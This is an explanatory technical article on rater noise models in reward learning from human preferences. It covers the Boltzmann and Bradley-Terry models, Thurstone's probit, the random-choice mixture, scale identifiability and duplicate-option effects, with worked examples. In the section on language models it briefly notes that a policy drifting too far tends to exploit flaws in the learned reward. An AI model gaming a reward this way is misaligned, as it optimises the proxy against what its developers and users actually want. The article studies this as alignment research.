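# Rater noise models in reward learning from preferences

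## From human comparisons to a learned reward

Reward learning from preferences is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a system should aim for from people's choices between two options, such as two clips of a robot moving or two chatbot answers. An algorithm uses these choices to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to every behaviour or text, and further training steers the system towards high numbers. For language models, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who choose, called raters, make mistakes, so every such method contains an explicit or implicit noise model, which gives the probability of each answer a rater could give, based on the rewards of the options.

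In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to do backflips, but it was unclear how to write a reward for that by hand. So a rater watched two clips of Hopper, each one to two seconds long, and either said which was better, called them equally good, or declined to compare them. The program stored each answer as two shares, μ₁ and μ₂, which were 1 and 0 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the rater chose the second, and one half each for a tie. It discarded pairs the rater declined to compare.

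Suppose the rater chose the first of two clips. A candidate reward function, here a neural network with one particular setting of its parameters, scores every moment of each clip, and the scores add up to, say, 2.0 for the first clip and 0.5 for the second. The reward gap, Δ, is the reward of one option minus the reward of the other, in this case 1.5. The noise model turns this gap into the probability that the rater picks the first clip. On the logistic curve that Christiano and colleagues started from (the Boltzmann model, the subject of the next section), that probability is 0.82. Another candidate that scored the first clip 1.0 lower than the second would give the same label a probability of only 0.27.

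The cross-entropy loss adds up how badly a candidate predicts the labels:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(first chosen) + μ₂ log P(second chosen) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. For the label above, the first candidate adds −log 0.82, or 0.20, and the second adds 1.31. As the predicted probability of a rater's label approaches zero, its term grows without limit, so confident wrong predictions add a lot to the sum. Training adjusts the network to make the sum small, which is the same as looking for the reward function that makes the whole set of labels most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood principle, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

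Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy, the rule by which Hopper picks its movements, on the learned reward. In the experiment, all the steps ran at the same time. The policy produced new clips, the rater judged some of them, and the reward function changed as the labels came in, while the policy was still training on it. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers judged themselves in less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright.

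The steps are the same for text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate them with an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. One model, asked who the South African president is, answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. For text, the reward function is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, and the policy is the chatbot. Policy training usually adds a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from, because a policy that moves too far tends to exploit flaws in the learned reward. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward function and fits the chatbot to the labels directly. Its loss still uses the same noise model to relate reward gaps to choices.

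Developers still use preferences and learned rewards to train language models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize RLHF in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but call it the dominant paradigm for aligning language models with human values. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, includes a reinforcement learning stage that uses an openly available reward model and no new human labels. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material, but doesn't specify whether people or other models supplied the preferences.

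### Why an error assumption is unavoidable

Even a team with good raters needs a noise model. Without one, the rater is assumed to choose the option with the higher reward with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B on Monday, and B to A on Thursday. Whichever answer has the higher reward, one of those two labels has probability 0. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels, so it is also 0, even if ten thousand other labels agree perfectly. Every reward function then has an infinite loss, and the data cannot be used to choose between them.

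A reward function that scores A and B exactly equal can account for conflicting labels on that pair only if the rater picks at random between equals, which is already an assumption about noise. Labels can also conflict when no question is repeated. For example, no three scores can put A over B, B over C and C over A.

Such contradictions are common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people rejudged pairs of chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). In the other 24, they switched to the other answer or no longer had a preference. Even when they had first called one answer much better, they preferred it again in only 34 of 46 cases (74%). The sample was small, and the pairs concerned how a chatbot used the raters' personal information, which may be an unusually delicate matter.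 But a single contradiction is enough to show that a rater is not infallible, and this test probably produced many.

Choosing the reward function that disagrees with the fewest labels implicitly assumes a noise model. It is the maximum-likelihood method for a rater who gives the wrong label with the same fixed probability p, below one half, however large the reward gap. If a reward function disagrees with k labels out of n, such a rater produces those labels with probability pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is largest when k is smallest.

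The choice of noise model matters because it changes what the same labels imply about reward. Suppose raters prefer A to B in 75 of 100 answers. On the logistic curve above, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1. If instead half of all answers are coin flips and the other half are always right, the expected rate is also 75%, but the gap could be any positive number. The labels for this pair alone cannot determine which model is correct. An algorithm that assumes one model when raters follow the other will misinterpret the labels, and more labels of the same kind will only make it more confident in the wrong answer. This mismatch between the assumed noise model and how raters actually answer is called misspecification.

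### Three jobs for a noise model

Christiano and colleagues used noise models in three ways in a single paper, and the three did not match. Their training loss assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time because, they wrote, human raters have a constant probability of error that does not vanish even when the difference in reward between two clips is extreme. For much of their testing, they replaced the human raters with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The mismatch is reasonable because a training likelihood, a claim about how people answer and a recipe for simulated raters serve different purposes, and a noise model that works well for one can work badly for another.

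Researchers disagree about whether a noise model used as a likelihood must be accurate to produce a useful reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that a model that cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the right reward from their behaviour either. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward function only needs to rank responses correctly, and that an ordinary binary classifier can do this as well as the usual likelihood.

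Sun and colleagues are right that the order of the rewards is enough for picking the best of several finished answers. The case is weaker for training a policy under the penalty described above, because the sizes of the reward gaps also matter. In the solution Liu and colleagues give for that objective, the trained model's odds between two answers equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the reward gap between the answers and τ is the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward gap keeps the order the same but moves the policy as if the penalty were half as strong. Doubling τ would correct this, but no single change to τ can correct a distortion that stretches some gaps and shrinks others, which a wrong noise model may well produce.

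Researchers use simulated raters because real ones are slow, and because nobody knows the real raters' true reward, which is needed to score the result. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the benchmark *B-Pref* around simulated raters. It starts from a perfect rater and changes it in one way at a time. One version reverses a tenth of its labels, one errs more often when the gap in reward between the clips is small, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip pairs or declare ties. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well when the labels were correct and often poorly with the two raters that gave wrong ones. This is an informative stress test even if the simulated raters aren't lifelike, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each "may not exactly model real human behavior".

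Tests with simulated raters can mislead if they are read as forecasts of how a method will perform with people. If the simulated rater follows the same noise model that the training loss assumes, there is no misspecification, so the test cannot show how the method would perform with a different kind of rater. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that many studies evaluate new algorithms with simulated feedback. Christiano and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels directly on Atari games. Human labels mostly did as well as the same number of error-free synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. They suggested human error as one possible reason for the shortfall, along with inconsistency between contractors and the uneven rate at which labels arrived. On one robot task, human labels did better than error-free synthetic ones, apparently because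 the raters' instructions told them to favour an upright robot. A simulated rater that only adds errors to the true reward would not have reproduced this advantage.

Finally, a noise model is a claim about people that can be tested against evidence, and few people defend the common models without reservation on that basis. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the usual picture of a noisily rational, unbiased rater is too simple, and that a good model would vary with the person and the context and change over time. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, grants that the Boltzmann model misses much of how people decide but says it captures one important truth, that people err more when the options are close.

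The standard likelihood is also compatible with quite different explanations of why raters' choices vary. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to it: each response has a fixed value, each rater judges it with a personal bias, and the values and bias together fully determine the rater's choice. All the randomness then comes from which rater gets the question. Under these assumptions, the same person asked twice should never change their answer, but some raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when they were asked again after three days. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula also follows if the randomness is in the act of comparing. The likelihood's success in training is therefore poor evidence for any one explanation.

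### Where wrong and conflicting labels come from

Some labels are wrong because the two options are nearly equal in reward, so a small error in judgement can reverse the answer. Others are wrong because the rater was inattentive. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) counts momentary lapses and fatigue as random disagreement, and separates this from the systematic disagreement that stable habits of judgement produce. Bias pushes many labels in the same direction. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues describe an agent that learned a behaviour that looked good only from the raters' camera angle. Raters also have different tastes. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one rater prefers a 53-word answer while another prefers a 356-word one.

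The last of these may not be error at all. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they studied came from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and they object to methods that treat the dissenting label as noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly treats disagreement from lapses and unclear instructions as noise to remove, and disagreement from personal beliefs as information to keep. Ghafouri and colleagues argue, by contrast, that some raters have no real preference about the pair and either answer because the task demands it or form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. For such a label, there may be no true reward gap for the rater to get wrong.

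A tired rater's mistake, a random choice between two equally good options, and a considered minority preference can all be recorded the same way, as a 0 where most other raters gave a 1. The standard loss treats all three identically. Each reduces the estimated reward gap between the options, because the noise model has no other way to account for the disagreement.

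## The Boltzmann model of a rater

In the Boltzmann model, a rater choosing between options A and B picks A with probability

P(A chosen over B) = σ(βΔ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the rater picks the better option. At β = 0 every answer is a coin flip, and as β grows without limit the errors disappear. At β = 1 the formula gives these values:

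| Reward gap Δ | Chance of choosing the better option | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 269 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 7 |

For a choice among many options, the probability of each one is proportional to e raised to β times its reward:

P(c chosen) = e^(βr(c)) / Σ e^(βr(c′)), where the sum runs over every option on offer.

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the rater picks the three options 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With two options, the formula reduces to the logistic curve. Freedman calls this the dominant model for the safety finetuning of language models.

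### Deriving the curve from noisy values

The usual derivation starts from random utility, the idea that people choose the option that seems best to them at the time. A rater perceives each option's value as its reward plus a random disturbance, drawn independently for each option, and picks the option with the higher perceived value. In the standard version, the disturbance follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. A draw from it falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this version for raters of chatbot answers.

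Take β = 1, and suppose A's disturbance is x. Then A wins if B's disturbance is below x + Δ, which has probability exp(−e^(−x)e^(−Δ)). To get the overall probability, average this over every possible x, weighting each by the Gumbel density e^(−x)exp(−e^(−x)). Writing u for e^(−x), the average becomes

P(A chosen over B) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−u(1 + e^(−Δ))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution. The spread of the disturbances is proportional to 1/β. The same argument with more options gives the many-option formula.

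*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to a choice of dinner recipes, where the disturbance represents each person's taste instead of an error.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927 with normally distributed disturbances. In its simplest form, known as Case V, the disturbances are independent and have equal variance. Their difference is also normal, so the choice probability follows the cumulative normal curve. Statisticians call this the probit model. When scaled to match the logistic curve as closely as possible, the cumulative normal curve never differs from it by more than about one percentage point. At gaps of 1 and 2, the scaled probit gives 0.72 and 0.88.

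The logistic and matched probit curves differ much more in the tails than at small gaps. At a gap of 5, the logistic curve gives 7 errors per 1,000 and the matched probit fewer than 2. At a gap of 8, both error rates are tiny, but the logistic rate is more than 200 times the probit rate. Ordinary datasets of close comparisons therefore provide little evidence for one curve over the other, and the logistic curve is easier to compute with.

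Choices between pairs don't determine the exact distribution of the disturbances either. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other kinds of noise besides Gumbel, which he calls double exponential, produce the logistic curve for pairs, but that only Gumbel noise gives the Boltzmann probabilities for choices among three options.

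Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give another derivation that doesn't use perceived values. They assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. From the choice patterns with that average, they select the one with maximum entropy, which adds the least further information. The result is the Boltzmann formula, with a smaller β for a larger shortfall. They conclude that this kind of "good enough" choice is equivalent to Boltzmann choice.

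That conclusion is too strong for comparisons. With two options, the average shortfall is the gap times the error rate, so for a given gap the shortfall already determines the error rate, without maximum entropy. Suppose a rater's average shortfall is 0.25 on every pair. The rater then errs 25% of the time at a gap of 1 and 5% of the time at a gap of 5. A Boltzmann rater with the same error rate at a gap of 1 would err only 0.4% of the time at a gap of 5. The derivation justifies a separate β for each set of options. Using the same β for all of them is a further assumption, and most of the model's content comes from it.

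### From psychology to robots

Thurstone's model came from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength v, and A beats B with probability v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). Setting v = e^(βr) gives the Boltzmann model for pairs, so papers on language models usually call it the Bradley-Terry model.

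R. Duncan Luce derived the many-option version in 1959 from an axiom about choice, without assuming anything about disturbances. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that Luce's result gives each option a positive desirability. If that desirability is an exponential function of reward, the result is the Luce-Shepard rule, named after Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. Economists arrived at the same formula, which they call the multinomial logit model. Daniel McFadden worked on it in the early 1970s to predict choices such as how people travel, and he credits Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce in an essay for Access Magazine.

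Artificial intelligence researchers first used the formula mainly to infer rewards from demonstrations. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe how several groups arrived at it for different reasons before researchers extended it to comparisons.

Jeon and colleagues then proposed treating almost any human reaction to a robot as a Boltzmann choice. Their method requires the set of options the person could have chosen and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can treat this as a choice between completing its planned trajectory and following it only until the switch-off, then standing still. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, and a spoken instruction is a choice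 among sentences, each translated into the trajectories that fit it.

The approach is appealing because one formula lets a robot combine very different kinds of evidence about the same reward. But Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may guess an implicit set of options wrong, since nobody observes it. Ordinary comparisons avoid this problem because the rater sees both options.

### What the model assumes about errors

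The model assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. Two excellent answers with rewards of 101 and 100 are therefore as hard to compare as two poor ones with rewards of 1 and 0. For a given gap, the answers' length, subject and similarity make no difference. The assumption about similarity is doubtful. If two answers share most of their text, a rater who misjudges the shared part misjudges it equally in both, so the mistake cancels out and the comparison may be easier than the model predicts.

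The predicted error rate also approaches zero as the gap grows. At β = 1 and a gap of 10, the model predicts about 45 wrong answers in a million. A rater who sometimes presses the wrong key will make more errors than that, even on obvious questions, which is the main reason for adding random choices to the model.

The model assumes that errors are independent, so a wrong answer to one question doesn't make a wrong answer to the next more likely. Errors would be correlated if the rater were tired or had misunderstood the instructions. The standard training loss relies on independence when it adds up a separate term for every label.

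Finally, the model's rater is equally likely to make an error whichever answer appears first, because swapping the answers changes the sign of Δ and σ(−βΔ) = 1 − σ(βΔ). A rater who prefers longer answers fits the model only if length is part of the reward, in which case the algorithm learns to reward length.

Thurstone's Case V shares all of these assumptions, so replacing the logistic curve with the probit would not remove any of them. The logistic curve adds an exact rule for how reward gaps combine. If a rater picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both gaps are 1 at β = 1, so the rater should pick A over C 88% of the time. The matched probit predicts 89%. More generally, the gaps around any loop of comparisons must add to zero. Dong and colleagues use the size of the departure from zero to put a lower limit on how badly a single reward fits the labels.

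### Duplicate options

A well-known flaw of the Boltzmann model, for choices among many options, is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives it as one of two equivalent forms of Luce's choice axiom. In the other form, the probability of choosing an option from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller group containing that option, times the probability of choosing the option from that group alone. Luce proved that if every option has some chance of being chosen over any other, the axiom holds exactly when the choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form for some set of values.

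In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that the axiom fails when two options are nearly the same. Xu and colleagues give a simple example in which each message is a guess at a person's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" should each win half the time. Adding "feline" should split only the cat lovers' choices, leaving "dog" with 50% and giving "cat" and "feline" 25% each. But the Boltzmann model has to keep the odds between "dog" and "cat" at one to one, and because "feline" is as good as "cat", it gives each message a third.

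Bobu and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the first and just as short. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% of the 37 people in this group went left. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives less weight to options that resemble others, predicted 47.5%. The sample was large enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction, but too small to determine reliably whether the extra paths had a modest effect or none.

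In reward learning, this can reverse the learned order. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another, and raters choose among two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular messages split the 60% and get 30% each, while the less popular one gets 40%. Xu and colleagues show that a Boltzmann fit to these choices gives the less popular message the higher reward, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If raters see only one message of each kind, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the fit correctly ranks the popular kind higher.

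They found the same reversal in a small reward model trained on answers about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the raters and chose the more informative answers, which it had written, about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but did worse than chance when trained on sets of four that each included three of GPT-4's answers. This shows that the problem can occur outside a thought experiment, but an experiment with one question and simulated raters can't show how common it is in practice.

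Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the flaw because each one has only two options. Adding "feline" to the dataset creates new pairs but doesn't change how anyone chooses between "dog" and "cat". *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) notes that, for pairs, the classical justification of the model needs only Luce's product rule, which amounts to requiring that gaps add up to zero around a loop. The objection applies fully to demonstrations, where the options are all possible trajectories and many of them are nearly identical.

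Some training methods reintroduce the flaw even with pairwise comparisons. Xu and colleagues examine inclusive learning, which uses the chatbot's log-probability for a message as that message's reward. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and that the popular idea can be phrased in 10 ways and the other in 100. The fit makes each phrasing of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other. Because the other idea has ten times as many phrasings, the popular idea appears only 13% of the time.

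The psychologist Amos Tversky answered Debreu's objection in 1972 with a model in which people eliminate options that lack some desired feature, so that similar options compete mainly with each other. To use such a model, someone must specify which options are similar. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) instead estimates similarity from a neural network's internal representations of the options. It proves that exact duplicates then have no effect.

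### Why β and the scale of the reward are inseparable

In the formula for pairs, β and Δ appear only as a product. If every reward doubles and β halves, every choice probability stays the same, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Most implementations leave out β, which is the same as setting the assumed coefficient β̂ to 1. The learned reward is then in units of the rater's noise. When two options differ by one unit, the rater picks the one with the higher reward 73% of the time.

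The scale of the learned reward doesn't affect a policy that only maximizes it, because doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the scale does matter when the reward model's loss includes other terms, such as a penalty on large values.

The scale of the learned rewards also matters when a penalty holds a chatbot near its starting model. Suppose a team switches to more reliable raters, whose β is twice as large. The learned gaps between answers double. If a gap used to multiply the chatbot's odds of giving the higher-scored answer by 7.4, it now multiplies them by 55 under the same penalty, although the answers are no better or worse.

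Adjusting the penalty corrects for this only if β is the same throughout the dataset. If raters are twice as reliable on programming questions as on poetry, the learned reward gaps between programs will be twice as large as they should be relative to those between poems. The same problem arises when a robot learns from both demonstrations and comparisons, if people are better at one than the other. To measure β separately, researchers need information that the comparisons don't provide. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, fitted it to the answers people gave when asked to judge by a known reward.

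Comparisons also don't determine the reward's additive constant, since adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the gap between them. The constant doesn't matter when choosing between complete answers to one question, but Knox and colleagues show that it can reverse the goal in tasks that can end early. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes to reach a destination. Adding two points per step turns this loss into a one-point gain, so the best policy is never to arrive. Clips of equal length have the same reward gaps under both rewards, so the rater's answers can't be used to tell the two rewards apart, with or without noise.

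### What errors reveal about the size of a reward

Noise makes individual labels less reliable, but it also provides information about the size of the reward gap Δ. A rater who never errs picks A over B whether Δ is 0.1 or 100, so the labels show only the order of the options. Under the Boltzmann model, βΔ is about 1 if a rater picks A 73% of the time and about 2 if the rater picks A 88% of the time.

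Knox and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that error-free preferences based on the sum of rewards in a clip can fail to identify the best behaviour, even with unlimited data. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky action that is equally likely to win or lose. Losing has a reward of −10. The risky action is better than the safe one if winning has a reward of 11, with an average reward of 0.5, but worse if winning has a reward of 9, with an average of −0.5.

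An error-free rater who sees clips of the outcomes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases. The labels are identical, so an algorithm could learn 9 when the truth is 11 and choose the wrong action. A Boltzmann rater's errors distinguish the two cases, as these figures for β = 0.2 show:

| Reward for winning | Error-free order | Win chosen over safe | Safe chosen over loss | Best action |
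|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | win, safe, loss | 90.0% | 88.1% | risky |
| 9 | win, safe, loss | 85.8% | 88.1% | safe |

The algorithm doesn't need the value of β here. The risky action is better whenever the gap between winning and safety is larger than the one between safety and losing, and the two percentages show which gap is larger. But the differences are small, so detecting them reliably would take around 2,000 answers on each pair. A more careful rater would make this harder. With β = 1 and winning worth 11, the rater would err about 17 times in a million on one pair and 45 times in a million on the other, so the algorithm would need hundreds of thousands of answers.

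Knox and colleagues connect this to a distinction from economics. An ordinal utility function only ranks outcomes, while a cardinal one also measures how far apart they are, and decisions under risk require that measure. Economists classically obtain a cardinal function by asking people to choose between gambles. Raters could do the same here by comparing the risky and safe actions instead of their outcomes. Knox and colleagues also prove that error-free labels are enough if raters judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions, though whether people judge that way is an empirical question.

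*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) finds a similar contrast when an observer watches someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall per step shrinks to zero, it can work out the best action but has no general way to recover the sizes of the rewards. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann choices with a known β, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, once it fixes the rewards' total.

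The accuracy of these sizes depends on the assumed shape of the noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cautions that Boltzmann choice is not the only plausible model of a noisy but sensible person, and the choice of model can affect decisions. Suppose raters pick winning over safety 98.5% of the time and safety over losing 88.1% of the time. On the logistic curve, the reward gap between winning and safety is 2.1 times the gap between safety and losing, so the risky action is worth taking if its chance of winning is above 32%. On the probit curve, the ratio is 1.8 and the chance must be above 35%. If 2% of the answers are random and the rest follow the logistic curve, the ratio is 2.5 and the chance must be above 28%. An agent with a 30% chance of winning should therefore take the risk under the last model and play safe under the other two, although all three fit the same answers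 perfectly.

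## The random-choice mixture

In the random-choice mixture, the rater sometimes ignores the question and flips a coin, so errors never disappear however large the reward gap. The coin flip happens with probability ε, the random-choice rate. Otherwise the rater answers as the Boltzmann model predicts:

P(A chosen over B) = (1 − ε)σ(βΔ) + ε/2

The last term is ε/2 because half of the coin flips favour A. With β = 1, the two models predict these numbers of wrong answers:

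| Reward gap Δ | Wrong per 1,000, pure Boltzmann | Wrong per 1,000, mixture with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 269 | 292 |
| 2 | 119 | 157 |
| 5 | 7 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 50 |

The models make similar predictions at small reward gaps, but at a gap of 10 the mixture predicts about 1,100 times as many errors.

Half of the random answers are right by luck, so if 10% of answers are random, the error rate is at least 5%. For pairs, the mixture is equivalent to a rater who always follows the Boltzmann model but whose labels are then reversed with probability p, the flip rate. The chance that A wins is then (1 − p)σ(βΔ) + p(1 − σ(βΔ)), which simplifies to (1 − 2p)σ(βΔ) + p. Setting p = ε/2 gives the mixture formula exactly, so no set of pairwise labels can distinguish the two models. "10% noise" can therefore mean a random-choice rate of 10% or a flip rate of 10%. *B-Pref* simulates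 a rater that reverses a tenth of its labels, which corresponds to a random-choice rate of 20%. The conversion also changes with the number of options, because a random answer among four is wrong three times in four.

### Lapses and trembles

Psychophysicists call a random answer a lapse. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes how accuracy levels off at 97.5% if a child's attention lapses on 5% of trials, since half of the random answers are correct by chance. Economists call a random answer a tremble, which *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments* (Moffatt and Peters, 2001) defines as a decision made completely at random.

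Economists added trembles because people occasionally make choices that ordinary noise can hardly explain. *Experimetrics*, a guide to the statistics of economic experiments, gives the example of two lotteries where one is plainly better because it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level. In one set of experiments, people still picked the worse lottery about 1.5% of the time. A model with only bell-curve noise would need an extremely large error to produce such a choice, so a few of them can distort all its other estimates. If all of these choices were trembles, people chose at random about 3% of the time, since a random choice picks the better lottery half the time.

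Recent work on language models uses the same formula under several names. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a rater who either judges a pair carefully or labels it by coin flip. *Users as Annotators* (2025) writes the probability as 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is a careful rater's probability and η is 1 − ε, and lets η differ between users. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the mixture to choices that language models make, on the grounds that a model treats a difficult choice as a toss-up. That motivation fits the formula poorly, because the coin flip is equally likely on every comparison, easy or hard, and the Boltzmann part already makes close choices nearly random.

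### Where the 10% came from

Christiano and colleagues introduced the mixture to deep reward learning, with ε set to 0.1. They listed it among several changes to the basic method that had helped in early experiments, and wrote that a later section would analyse these changes. In that section, they remove other components one at a time, including the ensemble of reward networks and the regularization, but never the random-choice assumption. Because those experiments use synthetic labels without errors, removing the assumption could have shown how much it harms learning when raters are perfect, but not how much it helps when they make mistakes.

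Knox and colleagues remark that the paper doesn't explain why it sets the rate of random choices to 0.1. Their own version, which fitted the rate to people's choices, did not improve the predictions.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the 10% figure, writing the probability as 0.9P + 0.05. They did so for a more practical reason, to stop the reward network from overfitting to labels that might be wrong. They reported that their raters made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. A random answer is wrong half the time, so even if random answers caused every mistake, ε would be 10% to 20%. The true rate could be much lower, because some mistakes were presumably close calls that the Boltzmann part would cover.

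Evidence from perception experiments is compatible with 10%. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* estimated a lapse rate of about 10% because people's accuracy on easy two-choice questions peaked at 95%, and it cites earlier work that found rates below 20%. These tasks are quite different from judging which of two clips shows better play, and a rater's attention probably depends on the pay, the interface and the number of questions left.

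A single lapse looks like any other wrong answer, so *Psychophysical measurements in children* suggests estimating ε for a group of raters from the level at which accuracy stops rising, or from deliberately easy "catch trials". But mistakes on the easiest questions in an experiment can also come from poor perception, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however strong the evidence became. The same problem arises with rewards. A Boltzmann rater with β = 1 errs 4.7% of the time at a gap of 3. If that is the largest gap in the dataset, the rater looks much like one who never misjudges a large gap but answers 10% of questions at random, and so gets 5% of large-gap questions wrong.

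### How random answers distort a Boltzmann fit

Suppose a rater follows the mixture with β = 1 and ε = 0.1, but the algorithm assumes that no answers are random. On a pair with a true gap of 5, the rater picks the better option 94.4% of the time. Given unlimited labels for that pair alone, the Boltzmann fit converts this rate into a gap of 2.8. A true gap of 10 becomes 2.9, and no fitted gap can exceed ln 19, or 2.94, because the rater never picks the better option more than 95% of the time. A true gap of 1 shrinks only to 0.89.

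The learned reward therefore keeps small differences almost intact but compresses large ones. A slightly wrong answer and a disastrous one can get similar scores when raters compare each with a good answer. Because the distortion is uneven, adjusting the policy-training penalty can't correct it.

The squeezed gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A is better than B by 5 and B is better than C by 5, the fitted gaps for these two pairs add up to 5.6, but fitting the direct comparison of A with C gives 2.9. A single reward function cannot match all three gaps, so the result depends on which pairs the raters saw most often.

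Assuming too many random answers causes the opposite distortion. If a rater picks A 93% of the time, fitting the Boltzmann model gives a reward gap of 2.6, while fitting the mixture with ε = 0.1 gives 3.8 because coin flips account for most of the errors. At 95% or above, no finite gap fits best, so the learned gap keeps growing unless something else limits it. Ibarz and colleagues' loss limited this growth by penalizing the square of the predicted rewards.

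### How the mixture limits a single label

During training, each label pulls the predicted gap up or down. The slope of the label's loss with respect to the gap measures the strength of this pull. If a label favors B when the network predicts that A is better by Δ, the pure Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives a loss of −log σ(−Δ) and a pull of σ(Δ). At a predicted gap of 6, the loss is about 6.0 and the pull is 0.998. The more implausible the label, the closer its pull is to the maximum of 1.

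Under the mixture, the same label has the loss

loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(−Δ) + ε/2]

and differentiating gives

pull = σ(Δ) × (1 − ε)σ(−Δ) / [(1 − ε)σ(−Δ) + ε/2].

The first factor is the Boltzmann pull. The second is the probability that the rater was paying attention given the label, computed by Bayes' rule. At a predicted gap of 6 and ε = 0.1, an attentive rater would give this label with probability 0.0025, so the second factor is 0.0022 / 0.0522, or about 4%. The label thus raises the probability that the rater chose at random from 10% to 96%, and the pull drops to 0.04.

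| Predicted gap against the label | Boltzmann loss | Boltzmann pull | Mixture loss | Mixture pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 2.38 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 0.998 | 2.95 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 0.001 |
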